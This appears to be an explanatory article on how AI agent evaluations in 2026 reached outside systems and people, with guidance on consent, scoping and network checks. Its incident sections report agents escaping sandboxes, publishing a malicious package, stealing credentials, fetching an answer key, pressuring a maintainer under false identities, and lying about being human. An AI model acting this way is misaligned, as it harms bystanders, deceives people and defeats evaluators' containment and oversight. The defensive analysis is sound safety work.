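# Tracing what AI agents do to outside systems and people during and after an evaluation

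## What an agent evaluation records, and what it can miss

An agent evaluation is a test in which an AI model, called an agent, carries out a task over many steps using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Developers test agents before release to learn what they can do, and governments and specialist firms run their own tests. Because agents act on computers, they can affect systems and people that nobody meant to involve. Between July and September 2026, four organisations disclosed that this had happened in their tests: the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and Irregular, a company that builds and runs evaluations for developers. Tracing and remedying the effects of agents on outsiders is a new practice, and it takes most of its methods from computer security and from the ethics of experiments on people who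 did not agree to take part.

### From the task to the score

Most of the tests behind the 2026 cases were capture-the-flag exercises. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the set-up. Evaluators give the model a fictional scenario and tell it that a piece of secret information, the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model has to break into that machine and retrieve the flag by any method. Evaluators call this kind of simulated network a cyber range.

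The agent's commands run in a sandbox. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a sandbox as an isolated virtual computer that carries out the model's actions and limits which code can run and what it can affect. The sandbox returns a result, then the model writes some reasoning and chooses its next step. This repeats until the agent submits an answer or the evaluator ends the attempt. A run is one attempt by one agent at one task. A transcript is the record of a run, with the model's written reasoning, its tool calls and their results.

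Runs can be long and numerous. The runs in Anthropic's incidents each took roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, according to the assessment Anthropic published in September. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the usual load at thousands of simulations or more before a release, with a turnaround of two to three days. Nobody reads that much text, so a program scores the runs. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the program may do little more than compare the agent's submission with the flag.

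In one of Anthropic's runs, the agent published a harmful software package on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software comes. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. A scoring program that checks for the flag would correctly mark such a run solved or unsolved, but the mark would be the same if the agent had never used PyPI. The score also wouldn't show whether the agent had emailed a stranger.

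An unusual score is also a poor warning that an agent has acted on outside systems. OpenAI's agents spent days on other companies' systems looking for answers to an evaluation called ExploitGym, but OpenAI found that this did not improve their scores. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* recounts that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, fetched the answer key from the code-hosting site GitHub. A pass therefore no longer measured the model's skill.

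The transcript records far more than the score does, including the command that published the package. But a stored record helps only if someone reads it, and Anthropic did not find an incident from January 2026 until August, in transcripts that its first search had missed. The model's own commentary can also mislead a reader. In July Anthropic reported that its models had mistaken real systems for parts of a simulation, a conclusion it based largely on the models repeatedly saying so in their reasoning. By September Anthropic regretted making such strong claims on that basis.

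Some effects never enter the transcript because they happen on other people's machines after the tool has returned its result. An egress log, a record of the network traffic leaving the test environment, fills part of the gap. Equipment outside the agent's control keeps this record, so the log does not depend on what the agent wrote. It could show a connection to PyPI, but not the 15 installations on other people's machines.

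### The boundary, and what happens beyond it

The evaluation boundary encloses the systems, accounts and people that the test's designers meant the agent to act on. According to OpenAI's 4 August notice about outside testers (OpenAI, 2026), AISI meant the agents to be free to attack the specified simulated networks and retrieve a flag, but to leave everything outside the range alone.

The intended boundary of an evaluation can differ from its written scope, which states what the agent is authorised to act on, and from its network, which determines what the agent can reach. AISI's task prompt named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but it did not explain what the agents could do with their open internet access. Anthropic found that none of the prompts in its incidents stated which systems were in scope. Irregular recalls that the instructions in the scenario it describes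 did give the target's name and internal addresses. Both accounts can be true, because giving an agent an address to look at does not limit where else it may go.

An outside effect is any change that an agent's action causes in a system or person beyond the boundary. Anyone it reaches is an affected party, whether or not they notice. Copying data from a database also counts, because even though the database is unchanged, its owner now has to treat every password in it as compromised.

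It helps to separate an action from its immediate effect and its later consequences. With the PyPI package, the action was the upload. The immediate effect was that a harmful package was in a public registry until PyPI's security systems removed it. One of the systems that ran the package belonged to a security company, and the agent later used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. Removing the package did not invalidate those credentials. The agent did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package, so a list of the agent's chosen targets would have omitted the party it harmed most in that run.

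Later effects can also appear in another agent's run. In AISI's test, one agent left behind accounts and other artefacts (things an agent makes that remain outside the boundary), and later agents found and used them. One of those later agents, an OpenAI model, picked up an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

An unsanctioned action sometimes has almost no effect. The same OpenAI model made a server in its test environment reachable from the internet, but no evidence has emerged that any real system queried it. AISI still included this in its count of 19 unsanctioned actions, so the count gives little indication of how many people or systems were affected.

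### Four ways to the outside

Some tests include real people or services by design. For example, an evaluator testing whether an agent can run a small business might let it write to real suppliers. In such tests, the evaluator can list most of the recipients in advance. None of the 2026 cases began with planned contact of this kind.

In other tests the evaluator allows internet access for a narrower purpose. AISI allowed it so that agents could download tools and work in conditions closer to those of a human attacker. Irregular argues that some scenarios are unrealistic without it, because real attackers use the internet. The access may be partial. In the Kimi K3 test, the American firm Frontier Security had blocked most of the web but allowed a short list of addresses for installing packages, and GitHub was still reachable.

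Access can also stay open by mistake, and evaluators who believe a machine is offline are unlikely to watch closely for internet traffic. In Irregular's tests, the models were told in their prompts that they had no internet connection, but the machines had one. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew this until Anthropic reviewed its transcripts in July.

Finally, the agent may get past the isolation. ExploitGym gave OpenAI's models no direct internet access, but they got out through flaws in shared software. The evaluator's infrastructure is then among the damaged systems, and investigators have to ask which of its logs they can still trust.

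ComplexDiscovery warns against treating these cases as one repeated failure, which seems right because the remedies differ. Checking the network connection before the run would probably have exposed the fault in Irregular's environments. The same check would have shown AISI only what it already knew, and at OpenAI it would have shown that the direct route was closed, as intended.

### The cases of 2026 side by side

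The public record is thin for two of the rows below. Meta has not released a full incident report. Willison (2026) quotes its spokesperson, who confirmed that one of its models reached the internet through a misconfiguration by Irregular and exploited a weakness at another company. Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) dates that disclosure to 5 August. OpenAI has said that Irregular told it on 29 July about the activity of OpenAI models in Irregular's tests, but has not said when the activity took place.

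The first row concerns Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Its dates come from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and Forlini's timeline in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026). "First to notice" means the first party known to have recognised the activity as an intrusion or a breach of the test's limits.

| Case | Way to the outside | Affected parties | First to notice | Time to notice |
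|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Agents got past the isolation | Hugging Face; a customer of the cloud company Modal; account holders on other services | Hugging Face | A week at most (activity from 9 July, public notice on 16 July) |
| Anthropic with Irregular | Access left open by mistake | Three organisations; owners of the systems that ran the package; third parties in a fourth incident | Anthropic, searching stored transcripts | About three months for the earliest of the first three incidents; about seven for the fourth |
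| AISI's *Incident Report* | Internet access allowed | An open-source project and its maintainer; other GitHub users; GitHub | AISI's security team | Up to three days (25 to 28 July) |
| OpenAI with Irregular | Access left open by mistake | The owner of a website | Irregular | Not published |
| Meta with Irregular | Access left open by mistake | One unnamed company | Not published | Not published |

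The rows may overlap. Irregular had given a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real domain, and models from several of its customers targeted that domain. The Nightly's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 AI model hacked another company during cybersecurity testing* reports that an Irregular spokesperson told Reuters the Meta case was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The website in the fourth row, the company in the fifth and one of Anthropic's three organisations could therefore be the same victim, but no one has published the names. Irregular traces the problem to a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic reports a different scenario for each of its first three incidents, so Irregular's explanation cannot cover everything in the second row.

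The rates at which agents strayed are hard to compare. Irregular reports incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July search found six among 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500, and the later discovery brought the total to seven. At AISI, agents strayed in 10 of 122 runs, or about one in 12. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access, the task was hard, and in a number of runs a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that no solution existed within the intended limits. The AISI rate therefore can't be generalized beyond that exercise.

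Hugging Face is the only affected organisation known to have recognised an intrusion unaided. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had noticed nothing. In AISI's case, a maintainer refused the agent's code and a member of the public suspected that it was malicious, but neither had any obvious way to tell that it came from a government test. OpenAI's position is less clear than the table suggests. Its statement of 21 July (OpenAI, 2026) credited its own security team with discovering the activity, but the August timeline dates the decisive alert to 19 July, three days after Hugging Face went public.

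### Two sources of method

In incident response, an organisation that has been broken into preserves the evidence, contains the intruder, reconstructs what happened and restores its systems to a state that people can trust. Hugging Face closed the weakness, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials, reconstructed the sequence from more than 17,000 logged events and reported the matter to the police. The order of the steps matters because rebuilding a system can erase evidence. When OpenAI rebuilt a misused server in early July, before the Hugging Face intrusion, the rebuild also cleared the messages that agents had been leaving there for one another. Incident response is usually designed for a victim that has its own logs but does not know who the attacker is, and Hugging Face could not name the model at first. An evaluator has the agent's transcript but cannot see the victim's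 machines, so a full account generally needs both sets of records.

The ethics of field experiments offers guidance on how to treat the people an agent affects. In a field experiment, researchers study people in their ordinary surroundings, often without telling them. For instance, they may send invented job applications to real employers to measure discrimination. The field has rules about when researchers need consent, how much harm or lost time they may impose on bystanders, and when they must debrief people, which means telling them afterwards that they were part of a study, what the researchers did and why. Security practice offers much less guidance here because it tends to treat people as the owners of machines. In AISI's case, an agent using several false identities put pressure on a maintainer, who lost no data. A damage report that listed only compromised computers would leave the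 maintainer out. The rules for field experiments don't fit agent evaluations perfectly, because field experimenters choose their subjects, while evaluators don't choose the people a straying agent affects.

### The order of work

Before any run, evaluators decide whether the test may affect people who have not agreed to it, and if so, on what terms. They write down the test's limits and mark its traffic, so that a stranger who finds an odd request in a log has some way to learn where it came from. They also arrange to keep records that would let someone reconstruct the agent's actions later, because they can't log a run after it ends.

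Once runs are under way, someone has to notice when one of them has reached an outside system or person. This can happen at the time or in a retrospective review, which searches stored transcripts and logs for effects that nobody saw as they occurred. The next step is attribution, which means establishing which run, model and operator caused a given effect. Investigators then look for the rest of the damage and repair it, including artefacts that still work. They tell the affected parties and stay in contact with them, report to the authorities where that applies, and publish an account that outsiders can check. They also have to decide when to stop searching.

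In practice these stages overlap. AISI stopped its runs within an hour of the first alert and then spent days reviewing them. Anthropic sent its first notices three days after identifying the incidents, well before it knew of a fourth. An affected company may need to replace its passwords long before anyone can say which model took them, so it often has to be notified before attribution is finished.

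## Deciding whether a test may touch people who have not agreed to it

Some tests deliberately bring agents into contact with people who never agreed to take part. More often, the contact is a foreseeable side effect, as it was at AISI. Field researchers have dealt with both situations for decades, and evaluators can start from their rules.

### Consent, and when researchers may skip it

Most of these rules come from the Belmont Report, a 1979 American guide to research on human beings. Its principles are respect for persons, beneficence (limiting harm and increasing benefit) and justice in sharing the burdens. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) applied these principles to research on computers and networks, and added respect for law and the public interest.

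Respect for persons usually means informed consent. The researcher describes the study and its risks accurately, and the person can decline, or agree and leave later without penalty. Consent to one study doesn't carry over to another, and one member of an organisation can't consent for the rest. An evaluator could have a shop owner's agreement and still take up the time of an employee who reads the shared inbox and doesn't know about the test.

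US federal rules allow an ethics board to waive consent if four conditions hold:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The waiver does not harm their rights or welfare.
- The researchers could not practicably do the work without it.
- The subjects receive further information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

It is sometimes impracticable to ask everyone affected for consent. *The Menlo Report* gives the examples of the millions of people whose traffic crosses a major internet link and the owners of hundreds of thousands of hijacked home computers. An evaluator who already has a list of addresses can hardly claim that asking is impracticable.

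Minimal risk means, roughly, no more than the risks of daily life. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues work through a case that resembles a straying agent, in which a researcher runs live malware on a protected machine and it might still escape and infect other computers. They would have the board compare that risk first with the crashes and infections that users already face, and then with what the study could teach. The American Political Science Association's *Principles and Guidance for Human Subjects Research*, adopted in April 2020, treats an advertisement like those people already see as a minimal risk to each viewer, but no longer as harmless if researchers show it to enough people to change an election. For an agent that can send thousands of emails, the total harm matters as well as the harm from each email.

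The American Political Science Association (APSA) leaves much to researchers' judgement. It accepts that they may forgo consent when the risk is minimal, when asking would endanger people, when the design needs deception, or when the subjects are powerful. It gives a minister's reputation less protection than an ordinary citizen's, for example. But APSA also says that researchers should seek consent especially where people would plausibly refuse it, which counts against skipping consent because a refusal is expected.

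Psychologists have a tighter rule, which Defiance College's *APA Ethics Guidelines* reproduces from the American Psychological Association's code. They may skip consent only if they don't expect distress or harm and the work is a listed type, such as anonymous questionnaires or observation in natural settings, or if law or regulations otherwise permit it. They may use deception only if it has significant expected value and no honest alternative is feasible, and not at all if they can reasonably expect it to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.

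An agent can deceive people without writing anything false. APSA counts covert research, in which people don't know they are in a study, as a form of deception, along with lies about who the researcher is or why the research is happening. A completely accurate email would count as deception if it hid the fact that it was part of a test.

Debriefing is the usual remedy. Under the psychologists' code, researchers explain the deception as early as they can, and at the latest when data collection ends. They also correct misunderstandings, let people withdraw their data, and try to reduce any harm they learn of. A researcher who studies fraudulent emails by sending fake ones might argue that debriefing the people who were fooled would hurt them more than leaving them unaware. Under *The Menlo Report*, an ethics board, rather than the researcher, decides whether to allow that exception.

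### People who are not the subjects

These protections apply to research subjects, and a stranger who meets an agent may not be one. US rules define a subject as a living person about whom a researcher obtains identifiable private information, or obtains data by intervening or interacting with that person. An agent evaluation, however, mostly collects data about the model.

Research protections failed to cover people other than the subjects before AI, too. Humphreys (2015), in *Reflections on the Ethics of Social Experimentation*, imagines community groups putting up street lights in a slum to find out whether crime falls. The criminals are the subjects, so if they retaliate against the groups, the usual protections don't cover the people hurt. Humphreys thinks that overlooking such risks may do more harm than being too cautious about subjects.

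Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues ask whether an activity could harm people, even if those people don't count as research subjects. They also want researchers to plan for harm, with a list of whom to contact if something goes wrong. APSA similarly asks researchers to consider whether they need consent from people whom a study affects only indirectly. Evaluators should consider everyone a test could harm, because most agent tests would appear to involve nobody if only research subjects counted.

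### Three university studies that used strangers

In August 2020 two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota, Qiushi Wu and Kangjie Lu, tested whether someone could slip flaws into Linux, the open-source operating system, by hiding them in small fixes that looked useful. They sent the fixes, called patches, under false names to the people who maintain the code. The news site LWN later counted five patches. Three contained real flaws, and the maintainers accepted none of those three. The researchers said they had pointed out the flaws before anyone could merge them. The university's ethics board had decided this was not research on human subjects.

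The study directly took up a few hours of reviewers' time. The greater harm came in April 2021, when more poor patches from the same research group made maintainers suspicious. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, banned contributions from the whole university, and volunteers rechecked hundreds of its earlier patches. Wu and Lu apologised and withdrew their paper. They might have kept the surprise by asking the project's leaders for permission without telling the individual reviewers, much as a company's management authorises a security test without warning the staff. Humphreys calls this proxy consent. It is weaker than asking each person, but it would have let someone on the Linux side refuse.

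In the same year, researchers at Princeton and Radboud universities sent automated emails to websites, asking how they handled requests under European and Californian privacy law. The researchers used invented names and did not say that the emails were part of a study. Some emails cited the legal deadline for a reply. They reached hobby sites run by one person as well as large companies, and some recipients feared a lawsuit and sought legal advice. Princeton's board had also decided that the study involved no human subjects, because the questions were about organisations' practices. In December 2021 the lead researcher, Jonathan Mayer, apologised, stopped the study, told recipients to disregard the emails and promised to delete the replies.

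A privacy office can answer such an email in minutes, but someone who runs a website in the evenings may spend a weekend on it and pay a lawyer. Whether a message carries minimal risk therefore depends on who receives it, which an automated sender usually doesn't know.

The University of Zurich's experiment involved more serious deception. From November 2024 to March 2025, its researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Some accounts posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. For some comments, a model first guessed the other user's age, gender and politics from their earlier posts. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI content. The researchers also falsely told the models that the users had consented.

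In a draft, the researchers reported that the comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones. They told the moderators about the experiment only after it ended, and the moderators told the forum's members in April 2025. The university's ethics committee had advised the team beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but the advice wasn't binding. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish.

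The best defence of the Zurich study is that its subjects had asked for arguments, but they had asked under rules that promised human replies. It is also hard to describe guessing strangers' politics, or falsely claiming to have been raped in order to persuade them, as an ordinary risk of posting online.

Ethics review did not prevent any of this. The boards at Minnesota and Princeton decided that the studies did not involve human subjects, and the Zurich committee could only advise. APSA tells political scientists that they can't leave ethical reflection to a review board. Many company evaluators don't have a board at all, because the US rules mainly bind federally funded research and institutions that have agreed to follow them.

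### Agents that meet strangers by design

OpenAI's March 2023 system card for GPT-4 contains an early example. Evaluators at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, were testing whether the model could gather resources and act independently. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

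The harm was small, since one worker lost a few minutes on the kind of task people on the site do for pay. But the worker asked directly whether a machine was writing, and the model lied. The system card does not mention a debriefing. The evaluators could have hired someone who knew about the test and instructed that person to ask the same question. This would still have shown whether the model told the truth or made an excuse, which was the interesting result.

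AI Village shows what happens when the number of contacts grows. The non-profit Sage began the project in April 2025. A group of agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue a new goal most weeks while the public watches. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes two weeks in which the Claude agents tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained factual errors, and only a few dozen reached a person because the agents had invented most of the addresses.

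The charity Heifer International declined the agents' offer of a tool for checking eligibility for benefits. The agents then told other organisations that Heifer had validated the tool, and eventually that Heifer was deploying it globally. Heifer received few emails, so a count of emails received would put it among the least affected organisations, although it was the one whose name the agents misused.

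In December the organisers told the agents to carry out as many acts of kindness as they could, counting an act only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025) reports that the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails. A model-written summary on the same page, which may contain errors, credits one agent with 157 acts by Christmas Day. Because the goal rewarded volume and required a reply from every stranger, pursuing it was bound to burden recipients.

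Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, received one of the emails on Christmas morning and responded publicly with fury. Guido van Rossum, who created Python, answered another with only "Stop." Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reports that the email to Pike named its sender as an AI and warned that conversations with it were public by default. This disclosure didn't help much, because Pike could read it only after he had received the email.

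Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told the agents not to send unsolicited emails and soon extended the ban to comments and code contributions on GitHub. He conceded that the organisers should probably have acted during the earlier charity campaign, though he thought the emails had wasted very little time. Willison at first thought closing the accounts would be much better than instructing the agents, but then recognised that agents with free use of a computer could open new ones.

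By June 2026 the organisers had replaced the general ban with case-by-case approval. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, an agent that wants to contact a real person first submits the recipient and the text, and a human approves the request only if the message would be substantially valuable to the recipient. The agents had often overestimated that value or ignored it. Agents can still answer people who write to them first. A refusal is an instruction to the agent, so the system depends on the agent obeying it, but it does require a human decision before each planned contact.

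The project's appeal for Doctors Without Borders, made on the project's first anniversary in 2026, was less intrusive. Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the agents, posted it on the Effective Altruism Forum from an account marked as a bot and named AI Digest as its operator. Readers could quickly scroll past the post and did not have to reply.

### What European law adds

The EU's AI Act contains consent rules for some real-world tests. Article 60 lets companies try high-risk AI systems on people before putting them on sale. High-risk systems include those for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and AI in certain regulated products. A company needs an approved test plan and qualified people to oversee the test, which can normally last up to six months. The company must also be able to reverse or disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

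Article 61 requires informed consent before a person takes part. The company has to explain the test's purpose and duration, any inconvenience, the right to refuse, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. It must also document the consent and give the person a copy. Subjects can withdraw at any time without giving a reason and ask the company to delete their personal data. Law enforcement has an exception, because asking for consent might defeat the test, but the test must then have no negative effect on the subjects.

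The rules have applied since 2 August 2026 to providers of Annex III systems and of products in Section A of Annex I, such as toys, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The original Act covered only Annex III systems, as Taylor Wessing's *The Digital Omnibus changes to the AI Act* explains. The amending law also added *Article 60a*, which lets member states allow similar tests for Section B products, such as cars and aircraft.

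Few of the tests in this field would fall under these articles. The Act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, partly to check that it meets the Act's requirements. A trial of an agent that screens job applicants could fit that definition. A test of whether a general model can break into a network probably wouldn't, and neither would a test of an agent that asks shops for prices. The consent rules protect people who participate in a test, so they do little for someone an agent emails by accident.

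Article 2(8) excludes research and testing on systems that are not yet on the market, according to the consolidated text from Osborne Clarke (2026). The exclusion does not cover real-world testing, according to an earlier version from Osborne Clarke. European data protection law still applies in either case, and it covers the names and addresses that an agent collects. The reversal requirement is a useful standard even where it has no legal force, because it distinguishes effects that can be undone, such as a company's rejection of a job application, from those that can't, such as the twenty minutes someone spent answering an email.

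### Whether consent would spoil the test

There are serious reasons to test on strangers. An agent that behaves well with paid role-players may behave differently with a suspicious shopkeeper, and it is better to learn this from 50 people before release than from millions afterwards. Binksmith argues that people can see how well agents run a shop or organise an event only if the agents have contact with the real world. After the Pike episode, he also defended the value of observing how agents approach open-ended goals, according to Gizmodo's *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agents' Unsolicited Act of Kindness*. Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues accept that trying to avert every risk would discourage useful research. Asking for consent would also invalidate some studies, because a landlord who knows that researchers are measuring discrimination will presumably be careful not to discriminate.

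Willison objects that the experiment took time from people who had nothing to do with it. It would have done so even if every email had been accurate. Under *The Menlo Report*, only a benefit to society can justify a risk to individuals, so a developer can't count its own commercial advantage. Debriefing people doesn't make up for involving them without consent either. Humphreys separates control over taking part, control over one's own behaviour during the study, and control over what researchers do with the results. Asking people afterwards restores only their control over the results.

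I think the argument from realism is weaker for agent evaluations than for studies of discrimination by landlords. A discrimination study measures how landlords behave, so they must not know about the test. Most agent evaluations measure the agent, so the person it deals with can know a good deal about the test, as long as the agent doesn't. The Reddit experiment needed unsuspecting readers because it measured whether they changed their minds, but the TaskRabbit test did not need an unsuspecting worker.

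People who know they are in a test may be unnaturally patient or stilted, and the agent might notice. Humphreys describes arrangements that reduce this problem. In one, which he calls superset consent, people see a list of possible studies and mark those they would accept, without learning which one will happen. For example, a shop could agree to receive some AI-written enquiries over two months without ever being told which ones they were. The remaining weakness is that shops that volunteer may differ from those that don't.

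The expected benefit also needs more scrutiny than it usually gets. A study that can't produce a credible answer has little benefit to justify the burden it places on people. By the time of the kindness campaign, the AI Village organisers had already seen hundreds of attempted emails and knew that their agents exaggerated. I can't see what they could learn from several hundred more that justified sending them to strangers.

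APSA holds that a partnership never transfers all of the responsibility, so a developer that has an outside firm run a test would still bear some of it. Developers might argue that the responsibility belongs to the firm. Humphreys takes a version of this argument seriously, but only where the partner is genuinely independent and works to standards that deserve respect. An evaluator that depends on a developer's contract and works to the developer's release date is not very independent.

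### An agent that would email 200 small businesses

Suppose a developer wants to know whether its agent can arrange printing for a conference. The developer plans to have the agent email 200 small print shops, ask for quotations and negotiate. There is no conference, and nobody will place an order.

The evaluator should first write down what they can learn only from people who have not agreed to take part. If the agent asks shops for offers, for example, paid participants can show whether it writes a clear request, compares offers fairly and stays honest when questioned. The evaluator needs shops that have not agreed only to find out how ordinary shops respond to an unexpected message from an agent.

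The next step is to list everyone the test could affect. The list includes the owners and employees who read the inbox, real customers who would wait longer for their quotations, and any company whose name the agent might use to sound credible.

Then the evaluator estimates the time. The figures below are assumptions, which a small trial with consenting shops could replace with measurements.

| What the shop does | Shops | Minutes each | Total minutes |
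|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Deletes the email | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Sends a short reply | 80 | 10 | 800 |
| Prepares a full quotation | 20 | 45 | 900 |
| Reads the debriefing | 200 | 2 | 400 |
| **All shops** | **200** | **11 on average** | **2,200** |

The total is nearly 37 hours, or about $1,470 at $40 an hour. The average is only 11 minutes, but the 20 shops that prepare quotations, which are also the most conscientious businesses on the list, bear 43% of the cost.

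The plan does not meet the conditions for waiving consent. Print shops receive enquiries that lead nowhere, so the risk may be minimal for most of them. But it is practical for the evaluator to ask 200 businesses for consent, because their addresses are published. Many would plausibly refuse 45 minutes of unpaid work on a fictional order, and the plan deceives them about its purpose even though an honest alternative exists.

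In a better design, the developer recruits 50 shops and pays each $40 for up to an hour of its time. The shops agree that some enquiries over the next two months will come from an AI, but are not told which. The agent gets their addresses and nothing that reveals the arrangement. This costs the developer $2,000, while the original plan would have taken about $1,470 worth of time from people who had not agreed to give it. If the agent handles about half of the exchanges correctly, the 95% margin of error is roughly 14 percentage points with 50 shops, compared with 7 with 200. A 14-point margin is probably precise enough to decide whether the agent is broadly competent.

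If the developer still wants to know how strangers respond, it can first describe the full plan, including anything the test would conceal, to similar shops that will never receive the emails, and ask whether they would object to taking part. Athabasca University's *Principle E* suggests that refusal by more than about 5% should count against going ahead. Ten agreements would be too few to show that the refusal rate is below 5%, because even if one shop in five would object, there is about an 11% chance that ten chosen at random would all agree. It takes 59 agreements and no refusals to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%. The evaluator should find these shops through a paid survey panel, since sending them unsolicited emails would also involve people who have not agreed to be contacted.

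If the answers are good enough, the evaluator could approve a much smaller test on 50 strangers. The agent says it is an AI taking part in a test and asks one question that a shop can answer in two minutes, such as whether the shop prints on fabric. With another two minutes for the debriefing, the test takes at most 200 minutes of other people's time if it goes as planned. Someone with no stake in the result approves each message, sends the messages in groups of ten and stops at the first complaint. But if four of 60 shops in the survey object, the estimated refusal rate is already close to 7%, and the developer should not run the test.

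## Setting the limits of a test and marking its traffic before it runs

An evaluator can approve 50 short emails one at a time, but an agent that takes hundreds of steps on its own needs limits set before it starts. These limits belong in the agent's instructions, in the network around it, and in the agreement between the developer that supplies the model and the evaluator that runs the test. Irregular's capture-the-flag tests had faults in all three.

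### How an invented company turned out to be real

The scenario tested whether a model could help a malicious employee at a medium-sized company take data from a production database. Irregular's engineers made up the company's name. They usually check that no business or website has such a name, but this time they missed a little-known domain. They gave the models the company's name and the simulated machines' internal addresses, and incorrectly told the models that they had no internet access.

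In most runs the models stayed inside the simulation. In a few, usually after hundreds of steps, they targeted the real domain, where they extracted credentials and accessed a production database. One model went to another site with a similar name and took credentials that someone had posted there publicly. Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reports that Anthropic attributed the open connection to a "misunderstanding" with Irregular.

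Irregular usually had 48 to 72 hours for a round of tests, and its settings often changed between experiments, which could plausibly explain why it missed things. But a computer can run most of the checks below in seconds.

### Before the first run

The evaluator writes the scope first, because the later checks depend on it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) asks outside evaluators to state the targets, the permitted actions and the network boundaries in every prompt, and to phrase each boundary as an instruction. If someone has left a connection open, the instruction "You should not access the internet" still applies, whereas the statement "You do not have internet access" becomes false and gives the agent a reason to treat a real website as part of the simulation. Anthropic's preliminary analysis suggests that its models may have interpreted signs of a real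 connection in ways that let them keep believing they were in a simulation.

For Irregular's scenario, the prompt could have told the model to attack only the listed addresses, to stop and report if the database seemed to be anywhere else, and to stay off the internet even if the connection worked. A model that found the real domain would then have had a clear rule to follow. AISI's prompt also lacked instructions about using the open internet and against manipulating people. AISI explains that it had not been clear that models trained by their developers to behave well needed such instructions.

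The task must be solvable within the test's limits, so before the runs start, a person or a script should solve it using only the permitted connections. Anthropic now asks for confirmation that every challenge is solvable, because agents that can't solve a task the intended way look for other ways, and AISI is adding a similar check. This check would have caught the faulty prompt that made some of AISI's agents think they had to leave the range, but it would not have prevented every case, since some agents strayed even when they had the instructions they needed.

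Next, the evaluator finds out what the agent can reach, and does so from inside the sandbox. Reading the settings is not enough, because people misread them or change them later. A short program runs with the agent's own permissions and tries several ways out:

- looking up the name of an outside server
- connecting to a numeric address without looking up a name
- going through any web proxy on the network
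- repeating these attempts over IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, which administrators sometimes forget to block

The program should try to reach a server that the evaluator owns, so that the check doesn't bother anyone and the evaluator can use the server's log to confirm independently whether anything got through. By default, Anthropic permits only one outside connection, to the interface the sandbox uses to communicate with the model, and wants evaluators to verify this restriction before every evaluation.

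This check would have exposed Irregular's open connection before any agent started. If it took 30 seconds and the evaluator repeated it before each of 5,000 runs, it would use about 42 hours of machine time, but with 100 sandboxes working at once it would add only 25 minutes to the schedule.

A closed connection can still leave a way out, as OpenAI found with ExploitGym. Anthropic therefore also wants the model to try to escape before the evaluation begins. It wants this attempt made offline, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, with the model instructed to stop and report if it succeeds. A failed attempt is only moderately reassuring, because the evaluation may consist of thousands of runs and the model may find a way out in one of them.

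The evaluator then checks whether each invented name is already in use. A web search can miss obscure sites, so it is better to query domain registration records, public package registries, code-hosting sites and company registers directly. Irregular recommends repeating the check before each run because people register new domains all the time.

An evaluator can avoid most of this work in two ways. The first is to use a domain with an ending such as "test" or "example". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, reserved these endings in 1999 so that nobody can register an ordinary domain under them. However, an agent may recognise the ending and conclude that the company is fictional. The second is to buy the domain used in the test, which normally costs a few dollars a year. If an agent gets out and attacks that domain, it reaches the evaluator's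 own server. Either measure would have protected the owner of the domain that Irregular overlooked, but not the site with the similar name, because no evaluator can list every name that an agent might confuse with the right one.

Each run should get passwords, keys and accounts that exist nowhere else and expire when it ends. If the agent leaks one, it gives no access to anything outside the test, and a key found in an outsider's log can be traced to a single run. This precaution would have done little in Irregular's case, where the models took credentials from the real sites. It matters more when agents can find what other agents left behind, as they did at AISI. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from three US government agencies, goes further by recommending single-use infrastructure where possible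 and limiting communication between agents to the intended channels.

The evaluator also decides in advance which events will end a run. A program must be able to recognise these events, because people can't confer every time an agent does something odd. Irregular points out that ordinary security tools flag the attacks that models are supposed to make in these tests. A rule based on where the traffic goes avoids much of that difficulty. Under such a rule, the agent may attack simulated machines, but a single connection to an unlisted address ends the run. In Irregular's scenario, this could have stopped the model at its first contact with the real domain, long before it reached the database.

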